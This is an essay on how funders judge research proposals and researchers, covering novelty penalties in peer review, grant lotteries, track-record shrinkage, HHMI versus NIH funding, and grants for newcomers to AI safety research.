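Adam Shimi gives a reason to fund ideas that will probably turn out to be wrong. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, published by Conjecture, the AI safety company where he then worked, he said he wouldn't bet on any existing proposal for aligning AI but wanted more work on many of them. Copernicus's sun-centred model at first predicted observations less well than the old earth-centred one. The mathematician Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction" according to his friend Goro Shimura, and the conjecture they developed together later led to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimi saw something similar in research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. He disagreed with every solution proposed by then but thought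 the attempts had clarified what a solution would have to do.

If Shimi is right, a failed project can be worth more than zero. If each failure left behind something worth half a unit, the earlier long shot with a 0.2% chance of success would have an expected value of about 0.7 instead of 0.2, slightly more than the safe project's 0.6.

One commenter agreed that many great ideas first looked like garbage, but wagered that "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too". Shimi doesn't answer the useful question of whether the good ideas had anything in common that people could have recognised at the time. Another objection in the discussion was that the historical examples show odd ideas often solving some important problem, while AI safety researchers need to solve a particular one. A by-product therefore counts only if it helps with that problem.

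### How reviewers treat novelty

This would matter less if reviewers gave unusual proposals a fair hearing. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied how reviewers treat such proposals in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150 on hormone-related diseases, without knowing who had written them. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

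The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower on a 10-point scale than the least novel, other things being equal. That is a big difference, about one standard deviation of all the scores, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised scores.

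The estimate comes from 689 scores given to proposals from the university's own staff, because the team had enough information about them to adjust for things like publication records. But nobody can assign novelty at random, so Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average. Even if they were, the case for long shots could survive, because very novel work might deserve a lower average score and still include most of the hits.

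Finished papers are easier to check than proposals, because citations eventually come in. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* describes a study by Kyle Siler and colleagues of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest. On average, the accepted papers collected more citations than the rejected ones, and rejected papers that had reached peer review collected more than those that editors had turned down without it. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

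The editors' rejection of all 14 of the most-cited papers isn't good evidence that they were biased against the best work. They accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that eventually appeared somewhere, or about 8%, and choosing 62 at random would have missed the whole top 14 about a third of the time. The result does suggest that the editors weren't very good at spotting the best papers. If each top paper had been three times as likely as the average paper to get in, the chance of missing all 14 would have been only about 3%. Citations are also a rough measure of quality, since the most-cited papers often describe widely used methods rather than breakthroughs.

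*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a 2018 study, found that papers rejected by one journal went on to do worse than the median paper in the journal that finally published them, and this held for 93% of journals. On average, they got about 40% as many citations as that median paper. Rejection therefore seems to be quite informative about a typical paper, even if it is a poor guide to the few at the very top, which a hits-based funder cares about.

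Novel work can also take longer to have an impact. The World Economic Forum (2016) reports on an analysis of 773,311 papers from 2001, 11% of which combined existing knowledge in ways nobody had tried before. Highly novel papers had less impact at first and more later. A funder who judged her long shots after two or three years might give up on some too early.

### The trouble with famous examples

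The biochemist Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to turn messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, into a medicine. Funders kept rejecting her applications, and in 1995 the university demoted her. The immune system's violent reaction to injected mRNA was one serious obstacle. In 2005 Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that they could largely prevent this reaction by chemically altering one of the molecule's four building blocks. Few people paid much attention at the time. The main mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 rely on an alteration of this kind, and Karikó and Weissman shared a Nobel Prize in 2023.

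Karikó's work was clearly worth funding in hindsight. But reviewers in the 1990s had real technical reasons for doubt, and a success decades later doesn't tell us what probability they should have given it. We also hear about her because she succeeded, as with the absurd-sounding predictions that came true. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Carl Sagan's reminder that people who laughed at misunderstood geniuses "also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Its author thinks that when effective altruists err, they are usually too ready to reject mainstream opinion.

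### The dispute within AI safety

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field rewards people for working on easy problems. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on AI debate and gets some small but tangible results. Funders keep paying Bob because they can see his progress, while nobody can easily measure whether it helps humanity survive. If this happens across a field, most of the people left will be working on whatever produces results quickly.

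That explains how a field could drift towards easy problems, but it isn't evidence that AI safety has done so. Wentworth takes the drift as given and expects many people to disagree. He also grants that his model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. He doesn't think money alone would help, because he believes most newcomers lack the technical skill to make progress on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc.

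In 2026 the researcher Dan Braun posted a tribute to people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that hadn't worked out, or hadn't yet. He thought jobs and funding were biased against such work. He wanted to celebrate these people even if it had been obvious to many others that their work would lead nowhere, as long as the research wasn't likely to do harm. He had planned to list examples but felt uncomfortable choosing them without a more thorough analysis.

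Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wished Braun had instead praised ambitious directions that he was glad people had pursued, at least given what they knew at the time. Without such examples, Shlegeris couldn't tell what he thought of the tribute. His own example of a good bet was the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Returning to ARC*, a post by a researcher about to lead ARC's agenda, also calls that work "an ambitious bet" and says the safety community undervalues it. But Shlegeris thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field, because the people involved could have done something more useful. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. He couldn't name any ambitious direction he wanted the community to encourage more.

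Braun answered with a list of work he considered good bets, including some mechanistic interpretability, theory of deep learning, agent foundations (roughly, the mathematics of what an agent is) and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. So the two of them accept that a failed project can have been a good bet, but they disagree about which ones were, and praising ambition in general doesn't settle that disagreement.

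They also disagreed about money. Shlegeris accepted that jobs discourage ambitious work but doubted that funding does. Someone from Coefficient Giving wrote that they could quickly think of about $40 million in grants for more ambitious safety work over the previous year, and that the funder wanted to spend more. That is about a tenth of what it gave to AI safety in 2025, though the periods don't match exactly and the total probably left out some grants. Braun agreed that every research direction he had listed had some funding, but he was thinking more of the personal sacrifice. He guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI lab.

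Other commenters thought ambitious proposals should face a higher bar, partly because the people with the most ambitious plans tend to have less experience. One guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate such proposals, and that most of those people have strong opinions and are busy with research they find more exciting.

### Funding by lottery

If the best-informed people can't agree on which long shots are good bets, a funder could stop trying to rank them. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject proposals below a minimum standard, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. An odd proposal that meets the standard has the same chance as a conventional one.

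The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried awarding some grants by lottery in a programme for risky ideas in science and engineering. The programme ran from 2013 to about 2021 and made 183 grants from over 5,000 applications. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), published by DORA, which campaigns for better ways of assessing research, summarises a talk about the trial by Ulrike Bischler, one of the foundation's programme directors. Staff drew up a shortlist, and a jury that didn't know the applicants' names sorted it into top proposals, proposals good enough for the lottery, and proposals not worth funding. The top proposals went into the draw as well, so the foundation could compare the jury's choices with winners drawn from the same pool.

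The two groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers. The lottery also brought in more women, early-career researchers and people from small fields. Some jurors had reservations at first, but all came to favour the process. The comparison suggests that the jury's final choices did little to improve ordinary results. But if 1 grant in 50 produced a hit, the whole programme would have had about four, far too few to show whether the jury or the lottery was better at finding hits.

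The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science in the UK, has used a lottery since 2022 to award grants of up to £10,000 among applicants who meet its quality standard. About 60% do. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, so an applicant who met the standard had about a one in three chance. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications had grown from around 600 to over 1,100 per round. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of that change came from who applied. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

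Another version holds the lottery first, and reviewers read only the proposals drawn. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) describes a study of a German funder that did this. The researchers found that it can raise women's chance of success by almost a quarter, and say it can also save money and work.

A lottery throws away whatever the reviewers know, so its value depends on how well they can identify the best proposals. Suppose 300 proposals meet the minimum standard, 30 of them are excellent, and there is money for 100. A lottery will fund 10 of the excellent ones on average. Reviewers who can pick out 20 would do twice as well. If they can't tell which proposals are excellent, a lottery does just as well and saves them time. If they mark down the best proposals for being strange, a lottery does better. Journal rejections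 carry real information about typical papers, so a funder would probably lose something by ignoring reviewers altogether. She could fund the few proposals that they strongly agree on and draw lots among the rest.

A lottery also can't help a long shot that reviewers reject before the draw. If their minimum standard is that an idea sounds plausible, they can reject the same unusual proposals as before. And £10,000 is a small amount to award at random. Coefficient's average AI safety grant is more than a hundred times larger, so even several days of investigation would cost very little compared with the grant.

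## The case for betting on researchers with a record

An evaluator who can't tell which long shots will work may still be able to tell who is good at research. In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded him anyway but advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it and within four years had strong evidence that it worked. When he applied to renew the grant in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007.

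*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), a study of two ways to fund biologists, opens with this story. Like Karikó's, it proves little on its own, but it shows why many funders would rather judge the researcher than the plan. The NIH's reviewers were wrong about the plan, but the grant still succeeded because it went to the right person.

### Why people may be easier to judge than plans

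A researcher's skill and her sense of which problems are worth pursuing will probably be much the same a year after she applies for a grant, but her plan can change quickly. Evaluators may change it before the work starts. Hazell points out that a grantmaker can ask an applicant to expand one part of a project and cut another, change the length of the grant, or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. Once the work starts, the researcher may find out in the third week that her main experiment can't work, or that another team has just published it, and the rest of the money then pays for whatever she thinks of next.

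Some funders bet on the researcher without asking for a plan. In the post *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a pseudonymous grantmaker who distributes a private donor's money is keen to support, among others, highly competent people who don't yet know what to work on. The grantmaker admits that such people are hard to identify without knowing them personally or having seen them excel at something else.

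Kim wants funders to publish worked-out plans and then judge only whether an applicant can carry one out, which she considers much easier than assessing a new idea and an unknown person at once. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, and the writer doesn't have to run the project. But judging one thing is bound to be easier than judging two, so this doesn't show that people are easier to judge than plans. A commenter on Kim's essay thought it was far harder to predict whether someone will do good work than to recognise good work afterwards, and wanted funders to pay for results instead. That would help funders, but few people can afford to work for a year before being paid.

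The case for judging people is also weaker when a project has a fixed design. If someone wants $200,000 to survey 3,000 engineers, the plan won't change much, and an evaluator can learn a lot by reading it.

### What counts as a record

Published papers show that a researcher can finish something and get it past reviewers. They appear late, though, and a list of them doesn't show who had the ideas.

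Code is quicker to check, because an evaluator can run it. But it is weaker evidence of programming skill now that AI models can do jobs like the Bun rewrite. A useful tool still shows that its maker noticed what other people needed, which may be the more important skill for a researcher.

Other finished projects count too, such as a course or a dataset that people use. An earlier grant from the same funder is especially informative, because the funder can compare what the applicant promised with what she did.

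References can cover what a CV leaves out, such as how someone behaves when an experiment fails. They can also decide a grant. On Manifund, Joel Becker gave $150,000 to an early-stage AI safety research group in Sydney and described his latest view of it as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Another objection in the comments on Kim's essay was that referees have almost no incentive to be honest, and that people who knew someone as a software engineer may not know whether she could run an organisation. Evaluators can learn more from a reference by asking a narrower question, such as how the applicant compares with the last five people the referee supervised.

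The last kind of evidence is personal acquaintance. An evaluator who has worked with an applicant has seen her make many small decisions, including bad ones that she wouldn't mention in an application.

### How much weight a record deserves

A good result comes partly from ability and partly from luck. Suppose that ability has variance t² across researchers, and that luck adds noise with variance s² to each project. Over n projects the luck partly cancels out, and the variance of the noise in a researcher's average result falls to s²/n.

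The evaluator now has two estimates of the researcher's ability. One is the group average, which is off by a typical squared error of t². The other is the average of her results, which is off by s²/n. The best way to combine them is to weight each by one over its variance. The record then gets a weight of

n·t² / (n·t² + s²)

and the group average gets the rest. This is shrinkage again. With one project and t² = 1, it is the formula that Karnofsky used to discount big claims.

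The table below uses t² = 1 and s² = 4, so luck typically moves a result twice as far as ability does. The last column is for a researcher whose results average 3 units above the group's.

| Finished projects | Weight on her record | Weight on the group average | Her estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Nobody knows how much luck matters relative to ability in AI safety research. If they mattered equally, a researcher's first finished project would deserve a weight of 0.5 in the estimate of her ability. If luck matters more, most of that estimate comes from the group the evaluator compares her with. Choosing whether that group is all applicants or other graduates of a selective fellowship can then affect the estimate more than reading her paper.

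People tend to give one famous paper too much credit. Suppose a researcher's only project did as well as the top 1 in 740, which is 6.7 units above average on this scale. The evaluator should credit her with a fifth of that, about 1.3 units, which still puts her in roughly the top tenth of researchers. Her next project has a 0.7% chance of doing as well as her first, about five times the chance for a randomly chosen researcher, and a 27% chance of turning out worse than average.

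All of this assumes that the evaluator sees every project, but applicants choose what to list. If a researcher of average ability finishes ten projects, luck alone will put the best of them about 3.1 units above average. If she lists only that one, the evaluator will estimate her ability at 0.6. Listing her best four is more misleading. They will average only about 1.8 units, but the evaluator gives four projects more weight than one, 0.5, so the estimate rises to 0.9. The evaluator can avoid this by asking for everything the applicant started in the last three years, including abandoned projects. An evaluator who learns only that there were ten projects should attribute the first 3.1 units of the best one to luck.

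The earlier work also has to be relevant. ARM Fund looks for valuable work "especially in an area related to their grant application", and two of Bergal's reasons for rejection concerned a poor or missing record in the area. If the correlation between ability in the old field and ability in the new one is 0.5, the evaluator should halve the weight given to the record. Sixteen projects in the old field then get a weight of 0.4, which is lower than the weight for four projects in the new field. More work in the old field hardly helps, because its weight can never go above 0.5.

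### Funding people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, says it funds "people, not projects". In the period that Azoulay and colleagues studied, its investigators typically got five years of funding, could change direction freely, and expected a lenient first review. If HHMI let them go, it paid them for two more years while they looked for other funding. A standard NIH grant typically lasted three to five years and paid for a particular project. A researcher whose project had failed would struggle to renew the grant.

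The team compared 73 biologists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields and relied on grants, mostly from the NIH. Before the appointments, the HHMI group averaged 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1%, against 3.7 for the prize winners. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI's choices in earlier highly cited papers, funding, career stage and other respects. They also dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

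| Papers published | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Among the most-cited 5% | +55% |
| Among the most-cited 1% | +97% |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 23% to 215%. The same comparison without the weighting gives 44%.

HHMI's investigators also failed more often, publishing about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They also moved further from their old topics. This fits better with the idea that they were taking more risks than with the idea that HHMI had simply picked rising stars. The groups' output began to diverge only after four or five years, so a funder who gave researchers the same freedom for twelve months would probably see no difference. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

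HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random, and the weighting can correct only for differences the team could measure. Its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. The investigators also had generous budgets, and per dollar they didn't publish more papers than NIH-funded researchers. Even if the appointments caused the improvement, the study can't separate the effects of freedom, longer funding, lenient reviews and detailed feedback.

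A bigger problem for an evaluator deciding how far to trust records is that everyone in the study had an excellent one. Expert juries had picked both groups for their achievements and promise rather than for a particular project, so the results can't show that picking people this way works. They are better evidence about how to treat researchers once they are chosen, and suggest that a funder who has found an exceptional researcher shouldn't hold her to her original plan. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the same treatment might not suit the wider population of scientists who apply for grants.

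HHMI also kept reviewing the investigators it had chosen, and ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. How much investigators had published made no clear difference to the first decision but a significant one to the second. For each review, they submitted only their five most notable papers, although they published 29 on average in their first five years. This deliberately selective reporting makes sense for a funder that cares mostly about hits, as long as investigators are choosing from similar numbers of papers.

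### Hero licences

Asking for a record can become a way of telling people not to try. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a conversation set in 2010, when he had just started writing a Harry Potter fan novel. The novel later became the most-reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on a major fan-fiction site. In the dialogue, he gives himself a 10% chance of that much success. A sceptic named Pat Modesto thinks even 0.1% is generous, because Yudkowsky has never written Harry Potter fan fiction, hasn't read all the original books and hasn't asked any of the leading authors for advice. Pat asks which of his past feats could justify 10%, and Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license".

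Yudkowsky thinks Pat's estimates mostly reflect how much fans respect a writer. Pat counts the thousands of competing authors, though anyone can read the best of their stories and see how good they are. Someone trying something for the first time can't satisfy Pat, even if she is going to succeed. Before 1905, for example, Einstein was a patent examiner without a doctorate.

Pat has a good answer to this. Even the person who wins a lottery could not have given a good reason to expect to win, but it is still correct to give every ticket a tiny chance. Similarly, a record is useful evidence if people with one succeed more often, even though some people without one succeed too. Yudkowsky also wrote the dialogue after his novel had taken off, so he picked his example in hindsight.

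A missing record shouldn't rule a researcher out. In the shrinkage formula, n is the number of projects she has finished, so if n = 0, her estimated ability is the group average. An evaluator who rejects her for having no record is treating a lack of evidence as evidence of low ability.

One reader pointed out that Pat ignores an important fact, that the author has already started and feels the work is going well. The reader would doubt a physicist friend who thought he could probably solve a famous problem, but would move much closer to his estimate if the friend already had a solution in mind and was making progress on the details. Another reader replied that this doesn't meet Pat's standard, since anyone can say their work is going well. A funder can check that claim by asking to see a chapter.

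An evaluator spending a donor's money needs a reason to believe in the applicant that doesn't depend on the applicant's confidence. Yudkowsky needed nobody's permission, because he was deciding how to spend his own spare time.

### Easy problems and shared credit

Researchers can build a long record by choosing problems that almost anyone could solve. Wentworth has this worry about Bob, who gets steady results on AI debate while Alice makes no progress on eliciting latent knowledge.

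Suppose a strong researcher has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and an average one has a 2% chance, while on an easy problem their chances are 90% and 80%. Solving the hard problem multiplies the odds that a researcher is strong by five. Solving an easy one multiplies them by about 1.1, so even ten easy successes in a row are weaker evidence than one hard success. Failing at an easy problem halves the odds, while failing at the hard one lowers them by only 8%. An evaluator who just counts successes will therefore overrate researchers who choose easy problems and underrate those who choose hard ones.

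The evaluator can correct for difficulty if she knows the field or can find out how many capable people have tried the same problem and failed. But this won't give Alice a record. Even a strong researcher has a 35% chance of failing at ten hard problems in a row, and one who does will look to an outsider much like someone who was never any good. The evaluator would have to read Alice's failed attempts to see whether Alice had learned anything from them.

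If all of a researcher's papers come from one excellent laboratory, the laboratory's help raises every result, and it doesn't average out as luck does. Suppose this help varies between laboratories as much as ability varies between researchers. Sixteen papers from one laboratory should then get a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.8, and no number of papers can bring it above 0.5. This matters only if the researcher is about to leave, because otherwise the funder can count on the help continuing.

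HHMI tackled this by looking for a high-impact paper that the nominee wrote without their former mentor. By convention, biologists also list the junior researcher who did most of the work first and the head of the laboratory last. In AI safety, a fellow's first paper often has a mentor's name on it, and the easiest way to find out who did what is to ask each of them separately.

### Funding people you know

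Some evaluators openly give extra credit to applicants they know and think well of. They accept that wanting to fund friends is a bias, but they consider knowing how someone thinks and that she is trustworthy to be much stronger evidence than anything they could learn about a stranger from an application and a quick search.

*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* favors people its author has already seen do good work over people with good applications. The author doesn't consider it particularly important whether a grantee is a friend or past collaborator, but won't fund partners or plausible romantic interests. The author wants to collaborate with people who do good work and so often becomes friends with them, which also gives more time to observe their skill and character. The author expects most grants to be under $50,000.

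The shrinkage formula supports part of this. Someone who has worked alongside an applicant for two years has seen far more than one or two projects, including the failures, so selective reporting is much less of a problem. But the formula works only if errors cancel out over time. If an evaluator likes someone and therefore judges all her work a little too kindly, more years of friendship will make the evaluator more confident without correcting the error.

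Knowing one applicant better than another can also lead a funder to pick the weaker one without any favouritism. Suppose the bar for funding is an estimated ability of 1. A friend with a true ability of 1.3, whom the funder has watched through sixteen projects, will get an average estimate of about 1.04 and just pass. A stranger with a true ability of 2 and one visible project will get about 0.4 and usually fail. Both estimates are correct given her evidence, but she has much less evidence about the stranger. If she has a few hours to spare, she will usually learn more by investigating the stranger than by thinking further about her friend.

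## The case for making allowance for newcomers

An evaluator has even less evidence about a newcomer than about a stranger with one visible project. Because the newcomer has no finished work to count, shrinkage leaves the estimate of their ability at the group average, but their actual ability could be well above or below it.

On the scale used above for track records, luck moves a result twice as far as ability does. A newcomer has the same estimated ability, 0, as a veteran whose sixteen finished projects came out exactly average. But the newcomer has a 2.3% chance of being more than 2 units above average, while the veteran's chance is about 1 in 250,000. A funder who needs one ordinary job done has no reason to prefer either, but one who is looking for exceptional researchers and can stop paying those who disappoint should try the newcomer.

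This argument applies only to people who have had no chance to build a record. Someone who has worked full-time on AI safety for five years and finished nothing has had that chance, and their record is bad.

### Four kinds of allowance

An evaluator can ignore a newcomer's lack of a track record and judge the idea. In *Rolling opportunity seeds*, a call for bold research ideas, the British funding agency ARIA welcomes people with atypical backgrounds and puts an applicant's idea and motivation above her CV. This works well for evaluators who are good at judging ideas. Others give up the evidence in other applicants' records and gain little in return.

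Most entry programmes in AI safety accept other evidence of ability, such as good work in another field, a test task or a reference. Anthropic doesn't require its research fellows to have a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, and says that people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have done well. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students, lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. Passing a programming test is good evidence that someone can run experiments, but weak evidence that she will choose the right ones.

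Work in another field is harder to check, because the funder may not know what good work looks like there. The Long-Term Future Fund has handled this by asking someone who does. In one case, an academic wanted to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of an unfamiliar discipline, and an acquaintance in that general area said the applicant's published work was not rigorous by the area's standards. In another, a scientist in a neighbouring field told the fund that a supposedly new line of research was already common.

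Lowering the bar means funding a newcomer over a veteran whose application looks better. That makes sense if the scores are unfair to newcomers, for instance because reviewers expect early results that only a funded laboratory could produce. It also makes sense if the grant buys something the scores leave out, such as a trained researcher, but if neither is true, the funder is paying for worse research.

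The last option is a small first grant. The funder pays for a short piece of work, looks at it, and then decides whether to fund the rest. This gives the newcomer the track record they lacked, but it costs money and someone has to judge the result.

### Bergal's reply to a physicist

A physicist who had read Asya Bergal's reasons for rejecting applications to the Long-Term Future Fund asked how she would judge someone with a physics PhD, and whether she expected a track record in AI safety.

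Bergal thought some of the fund's most valuable grants paid for smart people to move into AI safety from other fields. She objected to missing track records in projects that are worthwhile only if someone carries them out exceptionally well. A physicist's first attempt at safety research generally isn't such a project, because most of its value lies in the physicist's move into the field. If the person turns out to be good, Bergal wrote, she has "in some sense paid for a whole lifetime of high-quality AI safety research". She therefore set a lower bar for these grants than for projects from people she already knew.

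As substitutes, she checked whether the applicant's work and credentials were impressive for their field and what referees thought, and she put a lot of weight on her own impression after a conversation. She also used the proposal to judge whether the applicant understood the topic.

*Career development and transition funding* lists a recent physics PhD who wants six months to study machine learning and try some interpretability projects among the people Coefficient Giving would support. The funder accepts that a candidate's plans may be unlikely to work out, as long as the candidate has thought about them carefully. A newcomer may also end up doing different work from the work an evaluator assessed. One past recipient, Bryce Cai, planned to spend his grant on introductory safety projects. Instead, he got an internship at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, built a test of how well AI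 agents can use protein-design tools, and now works there full-time.

Cai's case also suggests that "a whole lifetime" is too generous. He estimates that without the grant he would have moved into AI safety several months later, so the grant added several months of his work to the field. A grant adds a whole career only if the recipient would otherwise never have entered the field. Cai is also one of four recipients Coefficient chose to feature, so the typical grant probably did less.

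### When a small first grant pays

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one newcomer in ten is strong, and a full grant costs 5 units and returns 20 from a strong researcher and 2 from anyone else. Instead of giving every newcomer a full grant immediately, the funder could start everyone on a trial costing 1 unit and give full grants only to those who pass.

| Policy | Cost per newcomer | Return per newcomer | Gain or loss |
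|---|---|---|---|
| Full grants for everyone | 5.00 | 3.80 | −1.20 |
| Trial that sorts people perfectly | 1.50 | 2.00 | +0.50 |
| Trial that passes 70% of the strong and 20% of the others | 2.25 | 1.76 | −0.49 |

The imperfect trial provides some information, since 28% of those who pass are strong, compared with 10% of all newcomers. A full grant to someone who passes costs 5 units and returns about 7 on average. But only a quarter of newcomers pass, so the information is worth about 0.5 units per person tested. Each test costs 1 unit, so the funder would do better to fund nobody.

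A trial therefore has to be quite accurate to be worth running. If it passes 90% of strong newcomers, it can pass at most about 13% of the others. If it passes only 70% of the strong ones, that limit falls to about 2%.

Making trials more accurate is hard, but the imperfect trial breaks even if it costs about half as much, or if the work done during it is worth about half a unit. It has a positive return if the funder uses references and work samples to choose whom to test, and this raises the share of strong newcomers from 10% to 15%. If the share is above about 20%, the funder should skip this trial and give everyone a full grant. Bergal's point about careers also matters, because the imperfect trial gains about 0.2 units per person if a strong newcomer returns 30 units instead of 20.

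BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has made 1,359 small "rapid" grants averaging about $3,200 and 84 career-transition grants averaging about $63,000, based on the totals in its *Grants*. That is a ratio of about 1 to 20, whereas the example assumed 1 to 5. At 1 to 20, even the imperfect trial would gain about 0.26 units per newcomer. But many of the small grants pay for events, travel or computing, and a $3,200 project may well reveal less about a researcher than the example assumes.

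A fellowship is a much more expensive trial. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* offers technical fellows $6,400 a month plus a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. That is up to $62,000 over twelve weeks, before housing, meals and travel. Fellows can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months, and MATS decides using mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of their work. About 75% continue. If only one fellow in ten were strong, a 75% pass rate would mean passing at least 72% of the others, which would make the trial nearly useless for sorting. So the twelve weeks make sense mainly if MATS does most of the sorting at entry, or if the fellowship makes people better researchers.

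### The rules for early-stage investigators

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes a much more formal allowance for newcomers. Its *Early Stage Investigator (ESI) Policies* cover researchers who finished their last research degree or clinical training within the past ten years and haven't yet won a substantial independent NIH grant. Their applications get priority for funding if they score well.

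Reviewers at different institutes also treat a newcomer's short track record differently. According to *New & Early Stage Investigators*, from NIDDK, the NIH institute for diabetes and kidney disease, reviewers should focus more on the proposed approach than on the track record, and expect less preliminary data. According to *Early-Stage Investigator Eligibility*, from NINDS, the neurology institute, reviewers care more about potential than achievement but give heavy weight to the applicant's academic background. An applicant from a little-known university would probably prefer the diabetes institute, where reviewers come close to ignoring the missing track record instead of using academic background in its place.

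In 2021 NINDS also extended its cut-off for early-stage applicants by 11 percentile points, to give them the same chance as established researchers. NIH (2025) has since told its institutes not to rely on cut-off scores. Since January 2026 they have had to consider career stage alongside the full peer review, the mix of topics and the geographic spread of grants, so the allowance still exists but is no longer a set number of points.

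Figures from NIH (2026) for its standard research grants in the 2025 financial year show how the groups fared before that change. The third column is the number of people who won a grant divided by the number whose applications reviewers discussed.

| Applicants | Had an application discussed | Won a grant, of those discussed | Won a grant, of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 62% | 30% | 18.9% |
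| New to NIH, past the ten-year limit | 52% | 19% | 10.0% |
| Experienced, about to run out of NIH money | 60% | 28% | 16.9% |
| Experienced, with NIH money for next year | 69% | 28% | 19.6% |

Among applicants whose proposals reviewers discussed, early-stage researchers did slightly better than the best-established group, while newcomers past the limit did far worse. The priority rule probably explains part of that difference, but applications from newcomers past the limit may also have been weaker, since fewer of them reached discussion.

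The ten-year period starts at the degree, so it doesn't help a 50-year-old engineer who has just moved into medical research. AI safety funders want experienced newcomers like her. Coefficient's career funding, for example, is open to people at any stage, including professors who want a sabbatical to explore the field.

NIH's experience also suggests that an allowance can fund more newcomers without getting them started any earlier. NIH's *New and Early Stage Investigator Policies* records that new investigators' share of standard grants rose from 23.9% in 2006 to 31.8% in 2010, while their average age at first award did not fall. NIH (2026) announced a record 1,648 early-stage grant winners for the 2026 financial year, up from 1,144 the year before. But the average age of researchers winning their first such grant was 42 in 2025, up from 38 in 1995.

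### Rules for changing field

AI safety funders ask newcomers for less paperwork. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* offers up to $20,000 and requires a form that takes about 15 minutes. A decision takes about five days, and the grantee owes a short report within 60 days of finishing. People who have taken BlueDot's courses or are active in the field are more likely to get a grant.

BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* run from $20,000 to $200,000. Applicants must show that they have already started the transition, though "strong analogous work" from another field can count. Grantees must work full-time on the transition, send weekly updates, and regularly discuss whether to continue, narrow or change the plan. This gives BlueDot far more to judge than one final report would, but it takes staff time.

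Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, used a similar sequence. The funder accepted "evidence of future promise" in place of a track record, offered career funding that typically lasted about three months, and allowed larger renewals for project grants that had shown some success.

### Applicants whom other funders refused

Funds open to newcomers also attract people whom other funders have turned down, so the applicants to these funds are worse than average. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

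Suppose 100 newcomers apply to a first fund, 10 of them strong, and it accepts 70% of the strong applicants and 20% of the others. Only 3 of the 75 people it rejects are strong. If all 75 then apply to a second fund with exactly the same rules, that fund could do much worse, because only 4% of its applicants are strong, compared with 10% at the first. Even the perfect trial would lose money there, returning 0.8 units for 1.2 spent.

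Several donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund that they had backed projects because they were confident the fund would back them too, only more slowly. The fund had already rejected some of those projects. It often can't publish its reasons for a rejection, which may include private information about an applicant's honesty or competence, and other funders often don't think to ask.

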